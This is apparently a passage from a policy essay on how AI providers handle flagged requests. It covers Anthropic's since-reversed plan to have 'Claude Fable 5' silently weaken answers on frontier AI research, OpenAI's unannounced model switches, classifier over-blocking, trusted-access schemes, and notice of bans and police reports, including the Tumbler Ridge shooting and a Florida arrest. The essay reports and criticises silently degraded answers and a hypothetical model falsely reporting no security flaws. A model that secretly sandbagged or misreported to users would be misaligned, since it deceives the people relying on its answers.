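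Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, objected mainly to the concealment. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for hacking and biology, even if they were frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic hadn't simply built another visible classifier for AI research.

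Hidden mistakes are also harder to correct. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that Anthropic's earlier classifiers improved partly because users complained about being stopped for no good reason. Users can't complain about a flag they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost that feedback and much of the pressure to improve. Anthropic could also have widened the safeguard over time, and users would have noticed only that the model seemed a little worse.

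Even people whom the safeguard never affected became suspicious. Much AI safety research involves training models, and the essay reports that safety researchers were reluctant to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard. Mowshowitz argued that if users worried about sabotage in 3 per cent of queries, that would be far worse than openly switching to a weaker model in 0.3 per cent, even though 0.3 per cent is ten times Anthropic's estimate. His figures are hypothetical, but the argument holds whenever people depend on the answers, because they could suspect sabotage behind every disappointing reply.

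### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," the company told Wired, as quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Requests about frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would be notified every time, as already happened with requests about hacking and biology.

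Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company cited its terms of service, which ban using Claude to build competing models, and national security concerns, such as foreign adversaries using Claude to improve their own AI chips. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Lambert praised the quick change but said it didn't fully restore trust.

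Providers could also wrongly conclude from the episode that they should disclose less. Critics could object only because Anthropic had put the policy in writing, and outsiders would have struggled to detect it otherwise. The main protection against this is that employees would know about an undisclosed safeguard and could leak it, which would do far more damage than the system card did.

### What Fable users see now

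Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current arrangement for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. When a flagged request causes a switch in the Claude apps, the user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

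Programmers who use the API get no fallback unless they set one up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, says a flagged API request returns a refusal with a reason and a category. Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning get no fallback anywhere.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text that a user never wrote or saw may set off a safeguard. Anthropic says so in the help article, but a user could easily take a notice about one of these switches as an accusation.

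Anthropic also has a way to discourage probing without hiding anything. It charges for requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, if the classifier for biology, distillation or frontier AI development triggered the block. Misusers then pay for each failed attempt, but so do honest users whose requests are blocked by mistake. Anthropic limits the charge to these categories because they had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

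Even a visible notice may not reach the person who relies on the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on how outside testers coped with Fable 5, explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch between models in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to learn which model had solved a task. A manager who receives a finished report from an employee who used Claude would be even less likely to find out.

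### How much precision did visibility cost?

Anthropic admitted that users might see more false positives because it had to make the newly visible safeguard broader. It hasn't published that safeguard's false positive rate before or after the change, so any increase is hard to measure. Most of the complaints from June concern the hacking and biology classifiers, which were visible from the start. On the day of the reversal, a journalist from Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to Opus 4.8. The same question worked normally by the time the journalist's article appeared.

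Those classifiers show how much a wide margin can reduce performance. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, a safeguard switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 per cent of trials. Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent, Fable 5 84.3 per cent and Opus 4.8 82.7 per cent, so the switches removed most of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A further classifier, added on 30 June after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, flagged still more routine coding.

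By September, however, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It gave no figure, and the other categories may just be worse, but the listing suggests that within three months it had built a safeguard that was both visible and fairly precise. If so, secrecy helped Anthropic launch earlier more than it improved accuracy in the long run, and Anthropic could have launched with a visible but less precise safeguard, as it did for biology.

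### OpenAI's unannounced switches

OpenAI had already run into a milder version of this problem in February. GPT-5.3-Codex, built for its programming tool Codex, was the first model OpenAI rated as highly capable at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. At that point, only the test version of the command-line tool told users about the switch. OpenAI promised to add notices to its other Codex products within days.

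During that period, many programmers could pick GPT-5.3-Codex and get GPT-5.2 without any message. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user complained that "false triggers about cybersecurity" were locking people out. One thread can't show how many people the switches affected. OpenAI had at least made the policy public, and the older model still answered as well as it could. But OpenAI hurt users by rushing out the safeguard before the notices.

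OpenAI now tells API customers when it blocks their requests over cybersecurity concerns. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose activity passes certain thresholds may temporarily lose access to the models most capable at hacking, and its requests return an error code that gives the cybersecurity policy as the reason. If the customer gives each of its users an identifier, OpenAI can, after human review and warnings, cut off one person instead of the whole organisation. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

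Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) can also get the error on a single request, probably because OpenAI has no archive of their text to search, though it doesn't explain why. These customers can therefore tell more exactly which request caused the trouble, which helps honest engineers fix it but also gives misusers better feedback.

In 2025, ChatGPT users argued with OpenAI over model switching that wasn't related to misuse. That September, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. Later that month, paying users who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many were attached to, complained that another model was answering some of their messages without warning. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if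 asked.

Telling users about a switch only when they ask is weak notice, because only someone who already suspects one will ask. OpenAI had a better excuse than Anthropic, since it thought the other model would handle distress more safely and wasn't trying to give anyone a worse answer. Explaining the switch could also do harm. Someone who has just described a crisis may not want to read that software has classified her message as sensitive, and she might end the conversation, as users might after a warning about human review. A label that names the model without giving the reason would be honest and much less intrusive.

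### Five ways to respond to a flagged request

| Response | What an honest user loses | What a misuser learns | Is the user deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a category | The answer, but she knows what to rephrase or contest | That a classifier caught him, and for roughly what | No |
| Refusal without a reason | The answer, and any idea of what went wrong | That something caught him | No, unless the provider gives a false reason |
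| Visible fallback | Some quality | That a classifier caught him, and he still gets a weaker model's answer | No |
| Silent fallback | Some quality, and the chance to object or go elsewhere | Little from one reply, more from many | Yes, if she thinks the model she chose has answered |
| Silently worse answers | Quality, perhaps correctness, and the chance to object | Least from each attempt | Yes |

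A visible fallback to an older model is usually better for the user than a refusal. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score was 56 per cent. The gap would be smaller on tasks where the older model is much weaker, and a fallback is the wrong choice if the older model could also do serious harm.

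Showing the category of a refusal gives a misuser little information, since he already knows he asked about malware. It helps honest users more because they often don't know why they were refused. When a psychology question sets off a biology classifier, as one commenter on the essay thought had happened to him, the user can see from the category that the system misunderstood him and that he needn't worry about having broken a rule.

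If a safeguard silently switches a user to another model, she may make decisions in the false belief that she is using the model she chose. If the model silently gives her a worse answer, she is also misled about the answer itself. Suppose a hospital's security team asks a model to check its software, and the provider, unsure who is asking, has the model falsely report that it found no serious flaws. The team then puts the software into use. The essay asks why Anthropic didn't use hidden weakening against hackers, who are surely more dangerous than rival researchers, if it resists probing so well. A good reason not to is that it could also mislead legitimate users like the hospital's team.

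Passing off a degraded answer as a full one is different from keeping quiet about monitoring, because it makes the product itself misleading, and the user may base months of work on it. A reviewer who reads a chat without telling the user leaves the answer as it was, just as police who tap a phone don't change what the other caller says. The user may be wrong about her privacy, which matters, but a provider can correct that with a clear general notice and still say nothing about individual cases.

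A general notice on page 13 of a system card does not give users the protections that make placebos acceptable in drug trials. Researchers ask each patient to agree in advance that they may receive a placebo without knowing it, explain the risk, and can reveal the treatment in an emergency. The notice is especially inadequate when the launch announcement promises that users will be told about the other safeguards. A more prominent warning would be fairer, but it would spread the suspicion further, since everyone in the field would then know that any answer might be a placebo.

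A provider needs hidden measures mainly when it isn't sure that a user is planning harm, and those are the cases in which it is most likely to deceive an innocent person. If it is sure that somebody is planning mass murder, it can refuse, close the account and call the police. Defenders of hidden measures could say that such a user doesn't deserve an honest answer, and deceiving him does seem a small wrong, but the provider has little need to do it.

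A provider can refuse a request openly and still investigate the user quietly. If everyone who asks a certain kind of question sees the same refusal, a suspect can't tell from it that a person is looking into his account. The provider can keep watching for a pattern and decide later what else to tell him.

### Trusted access for people the classifiers get wrong

Some honest users will keep setting off safeguards however precise the classifiers become, because their work looks like misuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair the software or from a thief who has stolen it. Because the request alone doesn't show which, OpenAI began to check who was asking. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers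 who needed more permissive models could apply for an invitation-only programme.

Anthropic has similar schemes. Its Cyber Verification Program loosens the safeguards on its Opus models for people with a legitimate defensive purpose, and its Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

Trusted access schemes work only if users can see the safeguard. A programmer who doesn't know that OpenAI has moved her to an older model has no reason to verify her identity, and the researchers whom Anthropic planned to slow down in secret couldn't have applied for an exemption. Trusted access also reduces privacy, since users have to say who they are. OpenAI notes that approval doesn't include zero data retention, so OpenAI may still store a verified security firm's text.

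People without an employer to vouch for them will probably find it harder to qualify. A hospital pharmacist can show a licence, but a retired chemist, a self-taught programmer or a novelist researching a poisoning may have nothing comparable. OpenAI conceded that its scheme might not suit everyone, and said that in most cases it planned to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts.

More precise classifiers help these people without asking them to prove who they are. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from, specifying harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent in its tests. Fable 5 now answers most ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still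 go to the weaker model, and users see a notice when this happens.

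## When should users learn that their account was flagged, banned or reported?

Users can see a refusal or a switch to another model as it happens, but they won't know about a flag on their account, a reviewer reading their chats or a report to the police unless somebody tells them. OpenAI and Anthropic both have pages explaining how they handle warnings, bans and appeals, but neither company promises on those pages to tell users about the steps before a penalty or about a police report.

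| Moment | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags a conversation | No promise to tell the user | No promise to tell the user |
| A person reads it | No promise to tell the user | No promise to tell the user |
| Warning | Tells users about possible violations and their consequences | Warns users whose prompts it believes break its rules |
| Ban | "May notify" the user with details and reasons | Shows an appeal form after login, with no promise of reasons |
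| Report to the police | Doesn't mention telling the user | Doesn't mention telling the user |
| Government demand for data | Not covered on its enforcement pages | Not covered in its article on bans |

### Warnings, bans and appeals

OpenAI gives no criteria for when it won't notify users of a penalty, so a banned user who hears nothing can't know whether the company chose not to notify her or forgot. It is also inconsistent about appeals. In April it said that it reviews them, but on its moderation page, updated a week later, it says only that it "may reassess" a decision. OpenAI says it will tell people who report someone else's content "as appropriate" whether it acted, which is a slightly firmer promise than it makes to the person they reported.

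Anthropic asks banned users to log in and fill out an appeal form, and its Safeguards team can then investigate. Banned users can also delete their account or export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. These options reduce the harm of a wrongful ban. If Anthropic banned the novelist from the courthouse example by mistake, she would probably get her chapters back.

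A banned user might not be told why. Anthropic's listed reasons for bans include repeated violations of its Usage Policy, opening an account from an unsupported location and breaches of its terms, but it doesn't promise to say which one applied. The reason matters in an appeal, because someone who signed up while travelling needs to send different evidence from someone whose fiction set off a classifier.

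Anthropic's warnings come earlier and can also be wrong, so users can contest them by email. For API customers, warnings depend on how much rule-breaking Anthropic sees across the whole account, so an app company with thousands of users may not be warned about one user's violation.

Google has the clearest rule on government demands for user data. Its policy is to email the account holder before it hands over data, unless the law or the terms of the request forbid it, and to give notice once the prohibition ends. In an emergency, such as a threat to someone's life, it may wait until it learns that the danger has passed. The policy explains why notice might be delayed and when the delay should end, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does for its own reports to the police. When Google suspects that developers are misusing Gemini, it may email them before it limits or closes their access.

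### Why not tell users about every flag?

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, 100 of them dangerous. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 8 per cent of its flags would be correct. If the provider notified users at every flag, it would alarm about 1,000 innocent people and warn the 90 whose conversations were dangerous.

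The rule would also help the ten dangerous people whom the classifier missed. If users knew that every flag produced a notice, anyone who didn't receive one would know that his wording had avoided a flag. He could test a request on one account after another until no notice came.

A more accurate classifier would solve only part of the problem. If it wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of innocent conversations instead of 0.1 per cent, the provider would alarm 100 innocent people instead of 1,000, but would still warn the same 90 suspects.

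Most innocent users would also gain little from such a notice, because a flag that software or a reviewer later dismisses usually has no effect on them except that Anthropic can keep a flagged personal chat for up to two years. Users have a legitimate interest in knowing about that, but instead of emailing everybody, Anthropic could answer people who ask or shorten the period once a reviewer clears the chat.

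### After a person has read the conversation

Human review changes the numbers. Suppose reviewers read all 1,090 flagged conversations and correctly judge 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 95 per cent of the innocent ones. These rates are invented, and no provider publishes its own.

| Who would receive a notice | Innocent people | Suspects | Innocent people told per suspect warned |
|---|---|---|---|
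| Everyone the classifier flagged | 1,000 | 90 | 11 |
| Those the reviewers cleared | 950 | 9 | 106 |
| Those the reviewers didn't clear | 50 | 81 | 0.6 |

Users whom reviewers cleared have a stronger claim to notice than users whom only software flagged, and people in a similar position under US wiretap law normally get it. The numbers are also a reason to tell cleared users, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to do so.

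It is less clear that they would want an email about it. "One of our staff read your conversation of 3 May and found no problem" might reassure the novelist, but it could frighten someone who had written about her depression and discourage her from confiding in the chatbot again. Such an email would also show the nine suspects whom reviewers had wrongly cleared that their cover stories had worked.

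A log in the account settings would avoid much of this. Users who cared could check whether anyone had read their chats, and others could ignore it. If entries appeared only after several months and didn't record the outcome, someone probing the safeguards would learn little from them. OpenAI already logs staff access to consumer content, and EU users can probably demand much of this information, so the technical obstacle seems small. A provider would still need to leave out entries that could harm an ongoing investigation.

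Most people whom reviewers don't clear learn they were flagged when they are warned or banned. The provider has little reason to hide a warning, because it wants the person to stop. But 50 of the 131 people in this group are innocent, and they need to know what they are accused of.

### Bans without reasons

The best-documented complaint about an unexplained ban involves Google, though not its chatbot. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in August 2022 that a San Francisco father had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in February 2021 because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Two days later, Google disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal. He appealed and explained the medical reason, but Google rejected the appeal without saying why. He lost his email, photos and phone number, which Google also provided.

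Google had also reported him. A police investigator obtained the contents of his account, concluded that no crime had occurred and tried to reach him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. The father learned about the investigation from a letter the police sent him in December, about ten months after the ban. He sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account.

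In this case the police told the father more than Google did. Google's notice did at least give the type of violation, but he had to guess which picture had caused it, and his explanation didn't help. An appeal is of little use if the reviewer can ignore new evidence without giving a reason.

AI providers use the same reporting system. OpenAI's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house, may include information about the user, and the center passes the reports to the police. A parent who uploads a medical photo to ChatGPT for advice could end up in the same position.

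Providers sometimes have a good reason to delay an explanation. If OpenAI is tracing a network of fraudulent accounts, telling the owner of the first account how it was detected could help him protect the others. That justifies withholding the details for days or weeks, but OpenAI could still name the broken rule immediately. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act probably requires at least that much. Providers may also give no reasons because it is cheaper to send everyone the same message, which is a much weaker excuse.

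### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

On 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

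AI Governance Lead (2026), a Substack newsletter, writes that the flag was for gun violence and that members of the safety team had recommended notifying the Canadian authorities. If so, OpenAI's staff had noticed the danger, but the company didn't alert the police because the case didn't meet its threshold for doing so. O'Leary doesn't mention any such disagreement.

The shooter could see that OpenAI had closed the account, but the police knew nothing about it. In its April account of its safety work, OpenAI says that bans for violence are between the company and the user, "making clear they have crossed a line." That may be enough for someone who wrote something stupid in anger. But a ban tells someone planning an attack that they are being watched, without alerting anyone who could intervene.

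The shooter also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI discovered it only after the authorities released the shooter's name, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary doesn't say whether the shooter opened it before or after the ban. If it was after, the ban had the usual effect of a tip-off, and the shooter carried on with an account OpenAI hadn't discovered.

Before a provider bans someone over possible violence, or at the latest when it does, it should therefore decide whether to call the police. OpenAI aims to ban people immediately and investigates serious cases in more depth, but it doesn't say whether the ban waits for that investigation. Waiting would leave a possibly dangerous person with access for a few more hours or days, but OpenAI could refuse their harmful requests in the meantime.

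### How the test for calling the police changed

OpenAI has changed its published criteria for reporting to the police since the Tumbler Ridge account came to its attention. *Helping people when they need it most*, its August 2025 post on mental health crises, said only that OpenAI "may refer" imminent threats to the police. In April 2026 the company said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. It no longer expects a user to have mentioned a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

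O'Leary writes that OpenAI began refining the criteria with experts several months before her letter, so the work probably started before the shooting. She says that under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

A looser test finds more dangerous people but also reports more innocent ones. In the invented example, suppose a strict test, which requires signs of a target and a time, reports 40 of the 81 dangerous people and five of the 50 innocent ones. A provider that instead reported everyone whom reviewers hadn't cleared would reach 41 more dangerous people and send police to look into 45 more innocent ones. Even if that seems an easy choice after eight deaths, each of those 45 people could end up in a police file because of a novel, a joke or a bad night, and the provider might never tell them.

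Solomon wanted OpenAI to apply the new rules to old cases. After meeting its chief executive, Sam Altman, in March, he said the company would review past flags and report any cases to the national police, the RCMP, that its new standard required it to. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* says OpenAI's spokesperson didn't confirm this. If OpenAI did it, a user could be reported to the police for a chat that reviewers had decided not to report a year earlier, in 2025, under a standard that didn't exist when she wrote it. She would have a particularly strong claim to be told, since she couldn't have learned about the risk from any notice published at the time.

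According to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*, Solomon said OpenAI would include Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and law enforcement in identifying and reviewing high-risk cases. Involving outside experts would make it less likely that a company's staff alone decide who gets reported, but more people would read private chats.

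OpenAI uses less drastic options for people who may harm themselves. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may alert the parent when reviewers see possible signs of acute distress. It shares only what the parent needs to keep the child safe. In April it announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact to receive such alerts. Adults who set this up know in advance who will hear about a crisis, unlike with a police report.

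### What Canada's lawmakers proposed

Families of the victims are suing OpenAI in California, according to AI Governance Lead, which notes that Canada had no binding AI law at the time of the shooting. In one lawsuit, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have alerted the police to warning signs in a user's conversations, according to NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026). The families' complaint is not about whether OpenAI told the user, and a ruling for them would give providers a strong reason to report more people to the police.

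California's Supreme Court considered a similar argument in the 1976 *Tarasoff* case. It held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning them or calling the police. But a therapist knows the patient and usually explains the limits of confidentiality at the start, whereas a reviewer has only a transcript, and the user may never have read the provider's notice.

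The federal government introduced Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), also called Bill C-34, on 10 June. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and regulate large chatbot services as well as social media. The Commission would have to publish guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP, but the bill doesn't require companies to search for harmful content or report users to the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is broader than OpenAI's test because the danger needn't be imminent.

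Chatbot companies would have to publish a safety plan that includes any criteria they use to decide whether to report to the police, how many reports they made and which agencies received them. They would describe the circumstances of the reports to the Commission but would have to leave these out of the public version, along with anything else about the reports that could prejudice an investigation. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as a duty to publish policies and figures rather than a duty to report. Penalties could reach 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The law firm expects it to be years before all the rules are in force.

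The bill requires a social media company that removes an intimate image or child abuse material to tell the person who posted it, normally within 24 hours, and to let that person contest the decision. The chapter on chatbots gives no such right to a user whom a company has banned or reported. The Commission could fill this gap, since it may issue guidelines and codes of conduct to serve the law's purposes, which include transparency. It must consider privacy when it does so.

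Users would see one reaction, though. If someone expressed suicidal thoughts, or an intention to hurt themselves or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct them to a crisis service with a human available. This is close to notifying users of every flag, so the flag calculation applies. Most of the people interrupted over possible violence would probably be harmless, and the dangerous ones would learn that the software had recognised what they said. However, an offer of help is less alarming than an accusation, and a suspect wouldn't learn from it whether staff will read the conversation or call the police.

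Critics of the bill disagree about what is wrong with it. An Epoch Times article on its AI provisions, republished by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, argues that unclear duties and large fines will push companies to watch users more closely and give the police more of their chats. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest technology law clinic, has the opposite concern, that age limits leave open what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* reported on 24 November that OpenMedia, a digital rights group, had asked for a more independent Commission and for safety plans that protect users' rights.

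A clear rule on when to report would help reconcile these positions. It would close the gap CIPPIC identified and reduce the fear of penalties that might lead companies to report too much. But it wouldn't help a user who was reported by mistake unless it also specified when to tell her.

Pressure for tougher rules grew in September. On the 25th, British Columbia's attorney general said she had asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Four days later, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. It wasn't clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

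Karadeglija's *Government open to amending digital safety bill* (2026) reports that Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, told reporters after a committee hearing on 1 December that he was open to "reasonable" amendments. Conservative members had questioned him about censorship. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that he cited Tumbler Ridge to defend the bill. An amendment on telling users about police reports would fit easily among the rules on safety plans, but the debate has mostly been about free expression and children.

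### An arrest in Florida

In the Florida case, Anthropic did call the police. According to an arrest report described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), a 30-year-old woman told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she intended to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Early the next morning she mentioned getting a new gun and a "last chance". Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, and staff reviewed them before the company reported her. Deputies detained her without incident at her home in Bonita Springs.

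Anthropic hasn't confirmed how it handled the case. It generally gives user data to the authorities only under valid legal process, but it makes an exception for emergencies when it believes that sharing the data immediately may help prevent death or physical harm. The messages as reported seem to fit that exception, and few people would want a company to warn someone that it had reported her for threatening to shoot police officers. Silence was justified until the deputies arrived, when she learned of the report.

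The sheriff said the woman had used the chatbot like a "diary". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, infers that she didn't realise Anthropic's employees could read it. This makes the case harder to judge, because she may have been planning an attack or writing down a violent fantasy that she thought nobody would see. The public accounts don't show which, and her arrest doesn't establish that she was planning an attack.

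Whether she knew about the monitoring could matter in court. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony. Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that allows someone else to view them. A private diary wouldn't normally qualify, but prosecutors may argue that a chat does because staff can read it. Anthropic's notice that a team monitors conversations might then help convict a user who never saw it. A defence lawyer could reply that she wasn't threatening anyone if she believed she was writing to a machine.

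A prominent general notice that staff read flagged messages might also have kept her from typing the threat, which an individual notice sent after the flag could not have done. That would have spared her a felony charge if she didn't mean it, but it would have left the sheriff's office without warning if she did.

### How long should a provider stay silent after a police report?

Some of the people a provider reports will be charged and learn about the report from the case against them. Others will get a visit from the police, who may or may not explain where the information came from. The rest will hear nothing, because the police decided not to act on the report. This last group most needs notice from the provider, since they may have a police record that they don't know about and so can't correct. Telling them should also usually carry the lowest risk, because the police considered them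 the least dangerous.

The police have good reasons to want a report kept secret at first. Telling a suspect about it carries the usual risks of a tip-off and might also lead them to act sooner than planned. Officers may also need time to check whether a threat is real, and a provider can't know how far they have got. Canadian law already bars companies from revealing that they reported child sexual abuse material if doing so could prejudice an investigation.

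These reasons weaken with time. Most imminent threats either happen or pass within weeks, so a provider that reported someone because the danger was imminent can hardly argue a year later that it still is. Cheon and colleagues propose telling the user once the danger has passed, but somebody has to decide when it has. Providers may prefer never to send an embarrassing letter, and the police will nearly always want more time.

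If notification had a fixed date, most cases would need no active decision. The provider could tell the user after 90 days unless the police asked for longer. The US House of Representatives has approved the same limit for orders that stop companies telling customers about government demands. A judge, or someone else outside both organisations, would decide whether to extend the delay and would need a specific reason. The workload looks manageable. OpenAI made just over 200 reports in the third quarter of 2026, or about 800 a year at that rate. US judges authorised more than twice that yearly number of wiretaps in 2025.

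There would have to be exceptions. A letter might enrage someone who is still unstable, or endanger a relative he assumes reported him. In those cases, a doctor's or police officer's advice should take priority over the deadline. Victims' families could fairly object that notifying a person who frightened trained reviewers gives him more consideration than his possible targets get. But the notice would go out only after the police had had time to act, and mostly to people they had found nothing against.

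AI companies do not need a new law to start telling users about reports that the companies chose to make. No general rule in the United States stops OpenAI or Anthropic from doing so, although a court order or a specific statute can. They could begin with users who the police confirm are no longer under investigation, but this depends on the police replying.

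## What do published enforcement figures tell users?

Users rarely learn that their conversations have been flagged, reviewed or reported to the police, so published totals are the main evidence of how providers use these powers. Social media companies and their critics argued over such totals for years before chatbots arrived, and those totals had most of the weaknesses now found in AI providers' figures.

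### How social media companies came to publish figures

In 2010, Google began publishing the number of government demands it received, and other companies followed. Until the spring of 2018, these companies published almost nothing about what they removed under their own rules. That spring, YouTube announced that it had taken down 8.3 million videos in the last three months of 2017, and Facebook announced that it had disabled 583 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2018.

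In May 2018 a group of digital rights organisations and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, a short list of what companies owe users when they moderate content, under the headings numbers, notice and appeal. Companies should publish how many posts they remove and how many accounts they suspend, broken down by rule and by who or what raised the flag. They should tell each affected user why they acted and let the user appeal to a person who had no part in the original decision. About a dozen large companies, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, endorsed the principles, but endorsement did not guarantee compliance.

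Under the revised version of December 2021, companies should publish more about their automated systems, including how accurate they are and how many appeals succeed when software raised the original flag. Companies should also publish the total number of successful appeals and the number of posts and accounts they restore without an appeal. They may skip individual notice in cases such as spam or phishing, but they should list these exceptions in their rules.

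The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) turned much of this into law. Since September 2023, large online platforms have had to send the European Commission a record of each moderation decision, without personal data. The Commission's public database now holds billions of these records. A ban for something typed in a private chat probably doesn't have to be included, because the duty covers only online platforms. Companies must also publish summary reports at least once a year, and the largest services must do so twice a year. The first reports in a common format were due in late February this year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

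### What went wrong with the social media figures

A German law that took full effect in 2018 made large platforms report how many complaints they received about illegal content. For the first half of that year, Twitter and YouTube each reported complaints about more than 200,000 items, while Facebook reported complaints about roughly 1,700. Facebook's figure was so much lower because the company had put the official complaint form where few people found it and left out complaints that arrived by other routes. The German authorities fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for an incomplete report.

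Appeal figures can mislead in the same way. In 2020 Facebook sent reviewers home because of the pandemic and couldn't always offer appeals. Its published number of appeals fell sharply, and a reader who missed the explanation could have mistaken the drop for a fall in wrongful removals.

Researchers have also found problems in the EU database. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Many of the records were inconsistent, and X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies between its records and its own reports. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs found that TikTok recorded more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. That gap is too large to come from users' behaviour alone, and probably reflects how much each company removes and what each counts as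 a decision.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic (2025) began publishing the number of bans, appeals and overturned bans in February 2025, when it launched its Transparency Hub. The figures now cover four half-years, and the last two columns below are calculated from them.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
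|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and appeals rose at about the same rate, while overturned bans rose 25-fold. It overturned more than one in ten appealed bans and about one in 270 of all bans (42,000 of 11.4 million), but neither figure is the share of bans it got wrong.

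The 10.6 per cent figure covers only people who appealed, and people who know they did nothing wrong are presumably more likely to appeal than scammers. The one in 270 figure is calculated as if every uncontested ban were correct, although some innocent users will have given up or opened another account. Reviewers can wrongly uphold or overturn a ban. An appeal in January may also concern a ban in December.

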